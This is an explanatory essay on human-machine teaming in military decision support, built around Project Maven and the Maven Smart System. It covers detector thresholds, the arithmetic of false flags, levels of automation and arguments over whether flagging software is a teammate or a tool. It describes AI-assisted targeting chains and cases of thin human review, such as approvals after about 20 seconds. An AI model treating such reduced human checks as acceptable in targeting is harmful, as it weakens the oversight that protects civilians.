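# Human-machine teaming and levels of machine autonomy in military decision support

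## How military flagging systems work and what the dispute is about

A military flagging system is software that searches intelligence data, such as drone video or satellite images, for objects or patterns and marks them for human attention. It is a type of decision support system, which gives people analyses, predictions or recommendations for a decision that remains formally theirs. Suppose such a system draws a box around a vehicle in drone video and labels it a rocket launcher, and an analyst looks at it, agrees and confirms the label. The dispute is about whether the analyst has used a tool or worked with a teammate.

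Military writers describe AI software both as a tool and in terms of teaming, sometimes when writing about the same software. The best-documented case is Project Maven, a US military AI programme that began in 2017, and the Maven Smart System, the platform that delivers its detections to users. When the US Army announced in March 2026 that it was bringing the platform into its training and education, it called the platform "an artificial intelligence tool". Richard Shultz, a professor of international politics, and General Richard Clarke, then the head of US Special Operations Command, had earlier written that the programme gave its users a platform for "human-machine teaming", in an essay for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point.

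Buyers who think of the system as a tool test it on its own, teach people to operate it and hold the operator responsible for the result. If they think of the system and its analyst as a team, they have to test the two together, because a good detector and a good analyst can still work poorly together. They also have to ask what information each needs about the other.

### An answer to unwatched footage

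Project Maven began because the US military had too few analysts to watch the video from its growing number of drones over Iraq, Afghanistan and the wider region. By one estimate in the Modern War Institute essay, US drones sent back more than 327,000 hours of video in 2011, or about 37 years' worth. The estimate for 2017 was roughly 700,000 hours for US Central Command alone, the headquarters responsible for the Middle East. Analysts, most of them at centres in the United States, interpreted the video and sent their findings to troops abroad. In 2016 Frank Kendall, then the Pentagon's head of acquisition, watched some video from small drones on a visit to Baghdad and asked who was analysing it, but nobody was.

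In autumn 2016, a Pentagon working group spent two months on possible remedies and chose commercial image recognition. The group showed Robert Work, the deputy secretary of defense, a demonstration in which software put dots on vehicles. On 26 April 2017, Work signed the founding memorandum, the Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017). The software's first job was to recognise 38 classes of objects, which the department had chosen largely for the fight against the Islamic State.

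Officially, Maven was a way of sorting footage. But the journalist Katrina Manson, who interviewed the programme's chief, the Marine colonel Drew Cukor, every week for a year, says in *Inside the rise of Project Maven and AI warfare* that Cukor and his backers meant from the outset to use AI to target people and objects. This bears on the question of tools and teammates, because some mistakes that are acceptable when an analyst checks a flag for an intelligence report are unacceptable when the flag is for a strike.

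The first versions, given to special operations teams, put boxes around vehicles, buildings and people, but they made many false detections and had trouble telling men from women and children. The Modern War Institute essay puts detection accuracy at around 50% in this period, without specifying whether half the boxes were right or half the objects got a box. Manson says in an interview with Hendrix (*Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, 2026) that in Somalia, analysts quickly stopped using the algorithms. The project then sent someone who knew the analysts' work to sit with them and tune the software to it. Opinion began to shift when an algorithm picked out a person hiding in bushes whom no human had spotted, although by Manson's account the technology stayed "extremely shonky" for years afterwards.

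Google supplied some of the early technology and left in 2018 after its employees protested against military work. Cukor then asked Palantir, a data-analytics company, to build a single display showing detections together with other intelligence, which was what the programme most lacked. That display became the Maven Smart System.

### The Maven Smart System in 2026

People often use "Maven" for both the programme and the platform. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, distinguishes the two. The programme includes many lines of work, among them the computer-vision models that find objects in imagery. The Maven Smart System is the software people use to view those detections and act on them. The same detections also go to several other platforms, according to *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*, a page from the National Geospatial-Intelligence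 Agency (NGA), which handles satellite and aerial imagery for the US government.

The government owns the platform and Palantir develops it, though Manson counts more than fifty companies that have contributed to it. NGA took over the imagery side, including the vision models, in January 2023, while the Chief Digital and AI Office paid for the licences and managed the text functions. In March 2026 the deputy secretary of defense, Steve Feinberg, ordered that office to take over all oversight of the platform. He also wanted the platform to become a programme of record, with a formal and lasting place in the budget, by the end of September.

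Use of the Maven Smart System has grown fast. CSIS reports more than 20,000 users in May 2025. James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, put the number at about 50,000 in January 2026 and above 100,000 by 22 September, according to *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). He linked the jump to the war with Iran. The count includes everyone who uses the platform, many of whom may never see a target. The Marine Corps, for example, opened it to all its commands on 1 October 2026 and now files its situation reports through it. About 5,500 Marines used the system in a single month last summer, according to *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026), and defence officials say the platform processes some 6 million pages of text a day.

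The data come from drones, satellites, radar, intercepted signals, documents and the positions of friendly forces. Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024, and industry sources told CSIS that the number has risen considerably since. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (Croxton, 2026) quotes the Pentagon's AI chief as saying the platform has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems. NATO bought a version for its European military headquarters in 2025 and declared it fully ready in June 2026, according to TVN24's *Obawy o system NATO. Producent zapewnia*, a Polish report drawing on Reuters. Germany and France have not adopted it for their own forces.

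Palantir's documentation lists six basic capabilities. Four directly concern operations: managing the battlespace, managing targets, planning, and computer-vision detection. The fifth helps staff decide which intelligence they may release to allies. The sixth is generative AI, in practice large language models, the technology behind chatbots. Users can question these models in ordinary language, and Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at NGA, told Manson that the models can find patterns over time in thousands of detections. Anthropic's Claude was the first model to do this work. In 2026, after a dispute with Anthropic over limits on Claude's use, the Pentagon told contractors to remove it.

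Flagging is therefore one function of a large platform, but much of the platform's targeting work begins with a flag. The dispute about teammates is also easiest to see in flagging.

### One vehicle, from camera to order

Suppose a drone captures an image of a truck with a rocket launcher on its back, parked at the edge of a town. Public accounts of Maven describe most of what would happen to that image. They give the least detail on how the system scores detections, so the description of that step below follows how object detectors generally work.

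Engineers first have to train the detector on images in which people have drawn boxes around objects and named them. In Maven's early days, collecting and labelling these images was slow manual work. Engineers bought hard drives and posted them to units in the field, which filled them with video and sent them back for curators and labellers to go through. Fifty or more drives could be in transit at once. A detector can be expected to do well only on scenes that resemble its training examples. When Pentagon teams later tried Maven's algorithms on small drone boats, the algorithms sometimes lost track of a ship because of spray on the lens.

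Once the drone is flying, it sends back video, which the detector processes one still image at a time. Wherever part of an image resembles something from its training, the detector produces an outline, a label such as "truck" or "launcher", and a confidence score, usually between 0 and 1. A score of 0.8 means an 80% chance that the label is right only if somebody has compared past scores with what the objects turned out to be, and found that about eight in ten of the labels with that score were correct.

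Someone picks a threshold, such as 0.5, and the software shows only the detections that score at least that much. This helps to explain a fault that annoyed the first users in Somalia, where boxes flickered on and off because the algorithm found an object in one still and missed it in the next. If the truck scores 0.53, then 0.48, then 0.55, its box appears, vanishes and comes back, although nothing has changed on the ground.

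The Maven Smart System marks objects with a yellow box. Early users had to choose between a box, which leaves the object visible, and a solid blob, which can hide details a person needs to see to check the machine's label, such as a weapon on someone's shoulder.

The analyst then looks at the truck and accepts or rejects the label. CSIS says that analysts remain responsible for this review and that the platform makes it quick. The Kentucky National Guard, one of whose artillery brigades used the system in the Middle East, said in 2024 that the system was not replacing the intelligence analyst's job. The review's value depends on how long the analyst looks and what else the analyst knows, which the interface does not determine.

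The analyst can then check the truck against other sources, which the platform puts on one map. A radar image might show metal in the same place, or someone may have intercepted a radio signal from nearby. Before the platform existed, analysts carried printouts between terminals that could not exchange data. Cukor has said that they spent 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it.

None of this yet makes the truck a lawful target. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study of how the Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed the system through exercises, lists the steps soldiers practise between finding a possible target and firing at it. They identify and locate possible targets, select the legally valid ones, rank them by priority and assign them to firing units. The software sends the request up the chain of command for approval.

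For a strike, a recommendation algorithm proposes a ranked list of weapons and aircraft within reach. In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, the user compares the options by time to strike, distance and fuel, picks one, orders the strike and watches the result through the same sensors. Analysts then assess the damage, and the platform stores their assessment. In 2020, the Army hit a target that an AI program had located and identified for the first time, when a rocket destroyed a tank in an exercise in North Carolina, according to OODA Loop's *AI warfare becomes real for US military with Project Maven* (2024).

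Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, said in March 2026 that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot", in a statement quoted by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. That fits the sequence above, in which a person gives the order, but it reveals less about the earlier steps. Manson found in 2023 and 2024 that the Maven Smart System's developers counted six points in their decision cycle at which a person took part. Computers were replacing people at three of these points, and at one the person's role was becoming supervisory.

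### Why most flags can be wrong

With a low threshold, the software flags more of the real launchers, but also more farm trucks and water tankers. Raising the threshold reduces these false flags but leaves some launchers unmarked. A better detector reduces this tradeoff but doesn't eliminate it. The right threshold depends on the consequences of a mistake, which vary by location. Manson was told that a miss hits water at sea but civilians in a city.

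Readers new to detection systems are often surprised by how much depends on the rarity of the thing they look for. Suppose a drone's cameras pass over 10,000 objects, of which 100 are real targets. The detector flags 92% of the targets, and it wrongly flags 5% of everything else. (These figures are invented and describe no actual system.)

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real targets | 92 | 8 | 100 |
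| Other objects | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 587 | 9,413 | 10,000 |

The detector has sorted about 95% of all the objects correctly. Yet of its 587 flags only 92 are right, or about 16%. Five per cent sounds small, but it is five per cent of 9,900 harmless objects, and they outnumber the targets by 99 to one. If p is the share of real targets among all objects, d the share of targets the system detects and f the share of other objects it wrongly flags, then

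share of flags that are right = (p × d) / (p × d + (1 − p) × f).

With p at 0.01, d at 0.92 and f at 0.05, this gives 0.157. In a place where 1,000 of the 10,000 objects are targets, 67% of the same detector's flags would be right. Where only 10 are targets, fewer than 2% would be. So the share of a system's flags that are right on an exercise range full of tanks is a poor guide to the share that will be right over a town with hardly any.

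Civilian engineers ran into this problem long ago with collision alarms in cars. *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* (Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba, 1997) pointed out that even a sensitive alarm with a low false-alarm rate will mostly go off when no crash is coming, because crashes are so rare, and that drivers dislike false warnings. Military analysts who switched off flickering boxes in Somalia reacted in much the same way.

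The detector in the example can still be useful. An analyst who checks its 587 flags looks at 94% fewer objects than one who checks all 10,000, and still sees 92 of the 100 targets. That is a large gain if nobody would otherwise be watching. But the gain depends on someone rejecting the 495 false flags, and the eight unflagged targets remain among the 9,413 objects that the analyst has no particular reason to check.

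If the programmers raised the threshold, the system might wrongly flag only 1% of the other objects but catch just 75 of the 100 launchers. It would then produce 174 flags, 43% of them right, and miss 25 launchers instead of eight.

Another way to reduce false flags is to add a second source. If a different sensor with the same error rates checks the 587 flagged objects, about 85 true flags and 25 false ones remain, so 77% of the remaining flags are correct. This is the best argument for combining many feeds on one map. But the calculation assumes that the two sources make their mistakes independently. A tanker that looks like a launcher to a drone's camera may well look like one to a satellite's camera too, in which case the second check helps much less than the calculation above implies. An analyst's check is likewise most useful when the analyst does not simply accept the system's flag.

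### Automation, self-determination, interdependence and teaming

Arguments about machine teammates are easily confused because the main terms have loose everyday meanings. Automation means that a machine performs a function that a person did or could do, within limits set in advance. Drawing a box around a truck is automation because a person could do it and engineers decided beforehand what counts as a truck and the score needed to flag one.

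"Autonomy" is harder to define. Robert Work, who founded Project Maven, told Manson that he divided it into autonomy "on the move", meaning drones and robots, and autonomy "at rest", meaning software that finds targets and pairs them with weapons, in a process that might one day run without people. Others use the word for any machine that works without constant attention, including a dishwasher. The property that matters in this dispute is more clearly called self-determination, which means the latitude a machine has to start, choose and complete actions without a person's prompt or approval. A highly automated process can leave the machine very little of this latitude. For example, a detector might process every frame of a video feed but be able to do nothing except draw boxes.

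Two parties are interdependent when each one's work depends on what the other does. The analyst and the flagging system plainly are, at least in a thin sense, because the analyst would never have seen the truck without the box, and the box leads to nothing unless the analyst confirms it. Human-machine teaming is an arrangement in which people and machines depend on each other's work to reach a common goal. By that definition, a unit that uses the Maven Smart System is already practicing human-machine teaming, and few people on either side would deny that. The two sides disagree about whether the machine is a member of the team, as the analyst at the next desk is, or a piece of equipment the team relies on.

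### Ten levels and four functions

Researchers needed a way to describe how work is shared between people and machines long before Maven. The engineer Thomas Sheridan and his colleague William Verplank drew up a ten-step scale in 1978 for the remote control of undersea vehicles. Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens gave it the form that most later writers use in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000). From the bottom up, it runs:

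1. The computer offers no help, and the human does everything.
2. The computer offers a complete set of alternatives.
3. The computer narrows the alternatives down to a few.
4. The computer suggests one alternative.
5. The computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves.
6. The computer gives the human a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. The computer acts, then necessarily informs the human.
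8. The computer acts, and informs the human only if asked.
9. The computer acts, and informs the human only if it decides to.
10. The computer decides everything and acts, ignoring the human.

For most readers, the biggest step is from level 5 to level 6. Up to level 5, nothing happens unless a person acts. At level 6, the machine acts unless a person stops it, and from level 7, the person learns of the action only afterwards, if at all.

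A single number for a whole system would hide too much, so the three researchers applied the idea separately to four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and carrying the decision out. A household smoke alarm, for example, senses smoke and identifies a fire without human help, so it ranks high on the first two functions, but it does not select a response or put out the fire. A sprinkler that opens by itself ranks high on all four.

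The scale is worded in terms of alternatives and approval, so it best fits the choice of a decision. For acquiring information, Parasuraman and colleagues described a different gradation, which includes a distinction useful for flagging systems. Software may highlight part of the data while leaving the rest in view, or it may filter the data so that the person sees only what it has selected. The yellow box can do either. If an analyst is already watching the drone's video, the box highlights, and the analyst can still notice an unmarked launcher on the screen. If the software scans a feed that no one is watching and sends on only its detections, the box is the result of a filter, and the analyst will probably never see the eight launchers that the software missed.

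The scale records who does what and who has to approve, but it omits two things that matter here: whether the person and the machine understand the truck in the same way, and whether either one changes after working with the other. Two systems could have the same levels on all four functions and differ completely in both respects.

The dispute therefore requires three tests, and the scale can help with only the first, self-determination. For the truck, that test is whether the software could choose where to search, drop a detection or start the next step without anyone's approval. The second test, shared awareness, is whether people and machine have an overlapping and compatible understanding of what is present, what it means and what may come next. An analyst may see an abandoned launcher beside a clinic, while the detector has only a label and a score. The third test, mutual adjustment,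 is whether the people and the machine both change their behaviour in response to each other. If an analyst rejects fifty boxes drawn around water tankers, the software should begin to treat tankers differently, and the analyst should learn which of the software's boxes need closer checking.

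## The case that such systems are teammates

The people who call machines teammates are mostly psychologists and military researchers. Their usual examples are a drone that flies beside a piloted jet or a program that takes over one crew member's job, and seldom an image detector. Lyons, Sycara and colleagues acknowledge in *Human–Autonomy Teaming* (2021) that the US military has been a main sponsor and promoter of the idea. Joseph Lyons works at the Air Force Research Laboratory. Much of the evidence concerns the human, particularly what leads a person to treat a machine as a partner.

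### Sharing a grade with a computer

In *Can computers be teammates?* (Nass, Fogg and Moon, 1996), 56 undergraduates ranked twelve items, including a flashlight and a loaded pistol, by their value for surviving in a desert. Each student then exchanged typed remarks about the items with a computer that had its own ranking, and afterwards ranked them again.

The researchers told half the students that they belonged to the "blue team" along with the "blue computer", and the other half that they were "blue individuals" working with a "green computer". Half of each group also heard that they would receive the same evaluation as the computer, and the rest that only their own work would count.

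The team label had no detectable effect, but the shared evaluation affected all seven measures. Students who expected to share the computer's evaluation felt more like part of a team with it, thought it more similar to themselves, and rated its information as better and friendlier. They also moved their final rankings closer to the computer's. If the groups were of equal size, that last effect was roughly 0.9 standard deviations, which is large for one sentence of instructions.

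But the computer gave every student the same information, and its ranking reflected no expertise. The program mechanically reordered each student's own ranking, moving the second item to fifth, for example, so that everybody faced the same amount of disagreement. Students who felt they were on a team therefore deferred more to a ranking that didn't deserve it. An analyst who felt that way about a flagging system would probably accept more of its boxes, including the wrong ones.

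The experiment included no human partners, so the claim that people respond to computer teammates as they do to human ones rests on a comparison with older studies of human groups. "Interdependence" here meant a shared grade. The computer did not depend on the student's work, whereas an analyst and a flagging system depend on each other's. Nass and colleagues thought the effect would carry over because people who use a computer for a task nearly always depend on its performance, and designers would only have to make them aware of this.

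### Telling people that the machine is a teammate

Two later experiments tested what changes when someone presents a machine as a teammate. Both come from Walliser's doctoral dissertation, *Social Interactions with Autonomous Agents* (2017). *Evaluating factors that affect trust calibration* (Shaw, 2022), a final report to the Air Force's research office, describes their design.

In the first experiment, sixty people played a game built to train US Navy personnel to defend ships against missiles. Each played with a partner they believed to be either a human or an autonomous agent. The supposed human was an accomplice of the experimenters at the next computer, and the supposed agent was a switched-on computer with nobody in front of it. The experimenters told half the players that the partner was a teammate and that they should aim for the best team performance. They told the others to think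 of the partner as a tool they could direct or bypass.

Players who had a "teammate" gave higher ratings on six of ten scales, including trust, cohesion and shared goals but, oddly, not "team perception". Their game scores were no better. The instruction worked about equally well for human and machine partners, although with only fifteen people in each group the experiment could easily have missed a difference.

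In the second experiment, with another sixty people, half of the pairs set goals and agreed on roles before the game, while the other half played a cooperative version of Tetris beforehand. The pairs that had set goals and roles gave higher ratings on nine of the ten scales, and this time they also scored higher in the game. It is unclear whether people did better with a machine or a human, because Shaw reports an advantage for the machine in the text but for the human in the key to the results table.

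This second result is the best experimental support for treating a machine as a teammate, since a method borrowed from human teams improved performance. But no participants did the same exercise with a partner described as a tool, and someone who has just decided who covers which missiles might well play better with any equipment.

In *The Perception of Teamwork With an Autonomous Agent Enhances Affect and Performance*, the same researchers (Mead, Walliser and Shaw, 2017) made the two players' tasks depend on each other. Ratings and performance improved, but behaviour did not change significantly. Players still rated human partners more warmly and talked to them more. Across these small experiments, people's ratings improved every time. Their performance improved when the work was interdependent or when they had settled goals and roles beforehand, but not when they were only told to think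 of the partner as a teammate. This fits Nass and colleagues' finding about the blue team.

### What makes a machine seem like a teammate

The most influential theory of what leads people to see a machine as a teammate rather than an instrument is *An integrative model of autonomous agent teammate-likeness* (Wynne and Lyons, 2018), which lists six factors. When Lyons and other colleagues asked workers about intelligent technologies they had used, about a third called theirs a teammate, and the six factors featured prominently in their reasons. In another study, people read stories about imaginary machines, and three of the factors (interdependence, rich communication and team focus) were each independently associated with how committed readers felt to the machine.

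The right-hand column below applies the six factors to a detector like Maven's, based on public descriptions of the software. Analysts who use it might answer differently, and under this theory only their answers count.

| Factor | What the user has to perceive | An image detector |
|---|---|---|
| Agency | The machine can act when and how it chooses | Low. It draws a box when a score passes a threshold that someone else picked |
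| Benevolence | It means to help the user | Absent. An analyst can at most trust the people who built it |
| Interdependence | Each party's work depends on the other's | High for the analyst. For the software, only in that its boxes lead nowhere unless someone confirms them |
| Rich communication | It can convey many kinds of cue | Low. It offers a box, a label and a score |
| Synchrony | It and the user have matching pictures of the task | Low. It has no picture of what the analyst is trying to find out |
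| Team focus | It builds a relationship beyond the task | Absent |

The detector does well on one of the six factors. The language models in the Maven Smart System would do better, because users can question them in ordinary English and they answer politely. The chat window might therefore lead an analyst to feel that the platform is a teammate, even though the boxes still come from the same detector with the same error rates.

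Stowers, Brady and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Teamwork Competencies in Human-Machine Teams*, ask less of a machine teammate. They argue that it must communicate, coordinate and adapt, but may not need every human social skill. They found that machines at the time had gaps in all three abilities. Language models have since closed much of the gap in communication. For coordination, Stowers and colleagues wanted the machine to keep a running model of what its teammate knows, wants and is likely to do next. A detector that processes one still image at a time has no such model.

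### Autopilots and wingmen

Lyons and colleagues distinguish a tool from a potential teammate by comparing two machines that a pilot might trust with their life. The pilot sets an autopilot's heading much as one picks a floor in a lift, but would recoil from a dangerous mission on which an autonomous drone replaced a trusted wingman. The pilot would have to wonder whether the drone would help when needed and whether it would understand the threat as they do. People ask the same questions about comrades, and Lyons and colleagues think that cooperating with such a machine draws on social habits that humans evolved for hunting and fighting in groups.

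In their terms, the autopilot is automation, while the wingman has autonomy because it can respond to situations nobody designed it for and has some authority to direct its own actions. Autonomy in this sense combines self-determination with the ability to learn and adapt. One system can show both automation and autonomy. In the Air Force's IMPACT project, a single operator directs several unmanned vehicles by calling "plays", as a coach would. Lyons and colleagues count the software's behavior as automation when it responds to an event in a way the operator agreed to beforehand, and as autonomy when it reassigns vehicles to meet a demand nobody foresaw.

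Lyons and colleagues then list five requirements for a human-autonomy team: a machine with a high level of agency, communication, a way for the human to understand the machine's intent, shared mental models (matching ideas of the task, the team and who does what), and interdependence. A flagging system plainly has interdependence and some communication. Someone defending it could point out that a neural network recognises trucks it has never seen, in images nobody programmed it for, and that this is a real form of generalisation. But Lyons and colleagues also require the machine to have authority to decide on action, and a flagging system can only mark the truck.

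Of three roles that a machine can play around a team, they associate decision support with helping individuals do their own tasks. For them, human-autonomy teaming is mainly about machines that act as equal members or support the team as a whole. Flagging systems are therefore peripheral in one of the fullest accounts of machine teammates, which was written partly from inside the Air Force.

Lyons and colleagues insist on real decision authority, but one sentence in their review, taken alone, is hard to reconcile with that requirement. They write that because machines are deterministic, the distinction between automation and autonomy "lies in the eye of the human beholder". If perception alone settled the matter, an analyst who took the detector for an agent would thereby make it one, and such systems could count as teammates after all.

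### Too much data for people alone

The military argument rests on the need to divide work between people and software, not on anyone's feelings. Project Maven began because drone video was going unwatched. Software can get through the footage, but people have to judge what a launcher beside a clinic means. On this view, armed forces should design, train and test the two as a pair from the start. Lyons and colleagues add that such teams could let fewer soldiers carry out the same mission, and that they suit missions too open-ended to specify in advance.

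Official research bodies have taken up the idea with varying ambition. In July 2019, the Department of Defense's basic research office gathered 21 researchers in Arlington, Virginia, for a workshop. Its report describes a future in which machines anticipate a human teammate's capabilities and intentions and apply what they have learned to entirely new situations. A more practical framework for evaluating teams comes from IDA, a research institute that advises the Pentagon. It pairs each measure of the human with one of the machine. For instance, evaluators who assess an analyst's attention and judgement should also assess the software's information processing and decision algorithms, because the team may fail on account of either the analyst or the software.

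Most of the examples in this literature are physical machines, usually aircraft or wheeled vehicles, but the definitions don't require a body. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), an expert committee's report concerned largely with military operations, treats dangerous physical work as a job for "embodied" AI in particular, but lists fast computation and large memory as strengths of AI in general. It also suggests that AI could coordinate a team by prioritizing messages and warning when members' goals conflict. A program could do all of that without a body.

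Researchers have used a software agent with no physical body to fill one of the three positions in a simulated drone crew of a pilot, a navigator and a sensor operator. Crews with the agent did as well as crews of human novices and worse than crews that included an expert. The agent could exchange messages in restricted English, but it failed to anticipate what its crewmates would need to know, so they had to ask, which slowed the processing of targets. Good human teams "push" information to each other before anyone requests it.

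A flagging system does better by this standard than one might expect, because it provides information without being asked. If analysts had to request every detection, they would have to watch the video themselves. But the detector does not assess which flags are worth interrupting an analyst for. In the earlier worked example, 495 of the software's 587 flags were wrong, and a human colleague with that record would soon be criticized for it.

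The argument from volume shows that people and software have to share the work, and it is a good reason to test them together. It is a weaker reason to call the software a teammate. Post offices divide work between clerks and sorting machines, and care a great deal about how well the two work together, but they do not consider the machines members of staff.

### A new actor in war?

Peter Layton makes a bolder version of the case, specifically about decision support systems, in *Human-Machine Teaming's Shared Cognition Changes How War is Made* (2025), a commentary for the London defence institute RUSI. He argues that people and AI both think, though in very different ways, and that when they work on a decision together, the thinking is spread across both. In his view, their actions then come from a combined intelligence unlike that of any purely human staff. Layton concludes that human-machine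 teams are new actors in war, which until now only humans have waged.

Layton's examples include Delta, a Ukrainian platform that merges information from many sources into a picture of the battlefield, and Lavender, which the Israeli military used to mark people in Gaza as suspected members of Hamas. Officers reportedly approved many of Lavender's recommendations after about 20 seconds. Layton sees this as shared cognition in which the balance had tipped towards the machine, and conjectures that such a tilt favours wars of attrition. In Layton's view, designers can and should set the balance deliberately.

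It's reasonable to say that a group can think in ways none of its members does. A headquarters with maps, clerks and radios did so long before AI. Radar, which is plainly equipment, also changed what an air-defence headquarters could know and how it reached decisions, but it would be strange to call it a member of the staff. Layton's argument supports the claim that the combination of people and software is new, but leaves open whether the software is a member or a very influential instrument.

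Layton's own account of AI makes it harder to defend counting such systems as team members. Layton writes that machine learning optimises a task while remaining unconcerned about what the task is. Nearly every definition of a team includes a common goal, and on Layton's account only the humans have a goal. The 20-second approvals are also a poor example of joint thinking, because an officer who barely looks has contributed very little thought.

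### From seeming a teammate to being one

The psychological evidence is about how people perceive machines. Nass and colleagues wrote that people behave "as if" computers warranted human treatment, while knowing that computers do not. A strong social response is not enough to make a machine a teammate. Lyons and colleagues give the example of Paro, a companion robot in the form of a baby seal, which gets such a response from people but has almost no autonomy and does nothing that anyone's work depends on.

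Whether a system seems like a teammate is also a poor guide to how useful it is. *Out of sync* (2026) compares a "supportive" agent with a "cognitive" one in a study of students who worked with AI agents for five weeks. Students rated the supportive agent as less helpful, yet they used words like "teammate" and "peer" more often when they wrote or spoke about working with it. The study cautions that word counts are a rough measure of what people believe, but these counts don't support the idea that people use such words more for agents that help them more.

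A banknote is money because people accept it, and perhaps a machine is a teammate because its crew accepts it. But *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026), which develops a questionnaire on the subject, points out that teaming is reciprocal, so one party's perception of the other as a teammate can't be sufficient. The analyst's acceptance of the detector therefore isn't enough to make it a teammate, because the detector has no attitude toward the analyst.

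The best reply rests on what a system does in the team rather than on how people perceive it. According to the National Academies, a team consists of members with different roles who depend on each other to pursue a goal, and an AI system belongs to it if it can take on a role and work interdependently. The system needn't resemble a human. The committee advises against designing AI to look or sound like one, and prefers to compare human-AI teams with teams of people and animals. Membership also gives the system no authority over the humans, because who is on the team is a separate matter from who controls whom. This answers two common worries, that "teammate" implies a mind and that it implies a loss of command. The term is also useful because it directs designers to decades of research on how teams coordinate.

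A flagging system meets this definition fairly easily. Its role is to search footage that nobody else is watching, and it and the analyst depend on each other's work. But the definition may be too broad for calling Maven a teammate to tell us much, because a radar set would also meet it. The radar has a role in air defence, and it and its operator depend on each other.

The committee's animal comparison helps to show that a flagging system lacks information about the person using it. Much like such a system, a dog that searches vehicles for explosives does one narrow job with senses far better than its handler's, gives a simple signal that it can't explain, and commands nobody. But the dog also watches its handler and picks up on a gesture or a change of pace, and the two have trained together until each can read the other. A detector of the kind Maven uses receives the video but nothing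 about the analyst who will look at the boxes it draws. If the analyst shifts attention from trucks to boats, the boxes stay the same until somebody changes the settings or retrains the software.

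## The case that such systems are tools

Many people who would call a flagging system a tool accept that some other machine could be a teammate, while others think no machine could. They use three arguments, which concern how much the software can do on its own initiative, what members of a team owe each other, and who is accountable for a wrongful strike. A person can accept any one of these arguments and reject the other two.

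### A threshold at level 5

The best-known threshold comes from researchers who believe machines can be teammates. O'Neill, McNeese and colleagues (2022) wanted *Human–Autonomy Teaming: A Review and Analysis of the Empirical Literature* to cover every experiment on teams of people and autonomous software, so they needed a rule for which ones to include. A later review, *Defining human-AI teaming the human-centered way*, treats the resulting concept as central to the field.

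Under their rule, a machine is a team member if it works interdependently with people towards a common goal, if those people recognise it as filling a distinct role that would otherwise need a human, and if it reaches at least level 5 on the ten-level scale. The table shows how they divide the scale, with the truck and its rocket launcher as an example.

| Level | Label in the review | What the software would do about the truck |
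|---|---|---|
| 1 | Manual control | Nothing |
| 2–4 | Automation as a tool | List possible responses, shorten the list or recommend one |
| 5–6 | Partial autonomy | Carry out its recommendation once an officer approves, or unless an officer vetoes it in time |
| 7–10 | High autonomy | Act, and tell the officer afterwards or not at all |

The third condition exists because a teammate needs some initiative. In O'Neill and colleagues' view, software at levels 2 to 4 only reacts. It has no discretion and can't do anything useful for the team unless someone has programmed that step in advance. People are therefore unlikely to see it as an agent. O'Neill and colleagues doubt that anyone could find a machine benevolent, for example, or in step with the team, without first seeing it as an agent.

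Software at level 5 takes more initiative. Fifteen of the 76 papers in the review used a simulator, some versions of which include a program called RoboLeader. The program manages the spacing of vehicles in a military convoy, suggests a new route when something happens on the road, and makes the change itself if the human agrees. O'Neill and colleagues put it at level 5, which they chose as the cutoff partly because earlier researchers had seen natural breaks in the scale just below level 5 and just above level 6.

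The lower break, between levels 4 and 5, is less natural than it looks. Suppose the software recommends a rocket battery for the truck. If the officer agrees and telephones the battery, that is level 4. If the officer agrees by pressing a button and the software sends the order, that is level 5, although the software's recommendation and the officer's power to refuse are the same. A contractor could add the button in a routine update, making a tool a candidate for team membership without improving its judgement. Many staff officers mainly advise and still belong to the staff, so advising without acting does not seem to rule out being a teammate.

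O'Neill and colleagues call the difference between automation and autonomy a matter of degree, and they expect the boundary to move as technology changes. They use the term "human-automation team" for people and software that depend on each other when the software falls below level 5. Such a group resembles a team, but the software isn't a member of it. The term describes an analyst and a detector rather well, though the Maven Smart System has many functions, which may not all be at the same level.

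The threshold also affects what a military buyer can learn from the research. O'Neill and colleagues left out an interview study of anaesthetists and nurses because it dealt with decision support rather than a specific autonomous agent. All the papers they kept reported simulations, including 57 of military or emergency work. Most of the experiments in this literature tested a different kind of machine from flagging systems, so they are weak evidence that flagging systems make good teammates.

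Carter-Browne, Paletz and colleagues (2021) propose a better test of agency in *There Is No "AI" in Teams*, a report from a University of Maryland laboratory. Despite the title, the report defends the idea of machine teammates, but only for AI that has its own view of the team's goals and a way to share that view. For example, if humans send a robotic vehicle to search one part of a disaster zone and its sensors suggest that there are more survivors in another, it should be able to tell them. A smart speaker that waits for commands is something the team shares rather than a member of the team.

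Even a machine with no power to act could pass this test by objecting to the plan. A detector like Maven's would fail. It will keep putting boxes around vehicles in a car park for as long as the drone circles there, and it can't suggest that the launchers are probably somewhere else.

The 2019 Department of Defense workshop imagined machines that anticipate their teammates' intentions, but described the machines of its day as "essentially tools, not teammates" because they needed a user's full attention and couldn't communicate or think well enough. The objection about communication no longer applies to the part of the Maven Smart System that uses language models, though it still applies to the detector.

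### Goals, commitments and something to lose

The second argument is that members of a team share goals, make commitments and answer to each other, and that software does none of these things, however much it can do unsupervised. This argument would apply even to a machine at level 10.

In a 1996 experiment, Clifford Nass led students to feel they were on a team with a computer. In a 2007 article on robots as teammates, he and Victoria Groom argued that robots lack humanlike mental models and a sense of self, so people may find them untrustworthy and reject them. In their view, teaming is a human activity, and animals and machines can help a team without belonging to it. This is compatible with the earlier experiment, because people who respond socially to a machine will also expect it to behave like a person in ways it can't, and will be disappointed.

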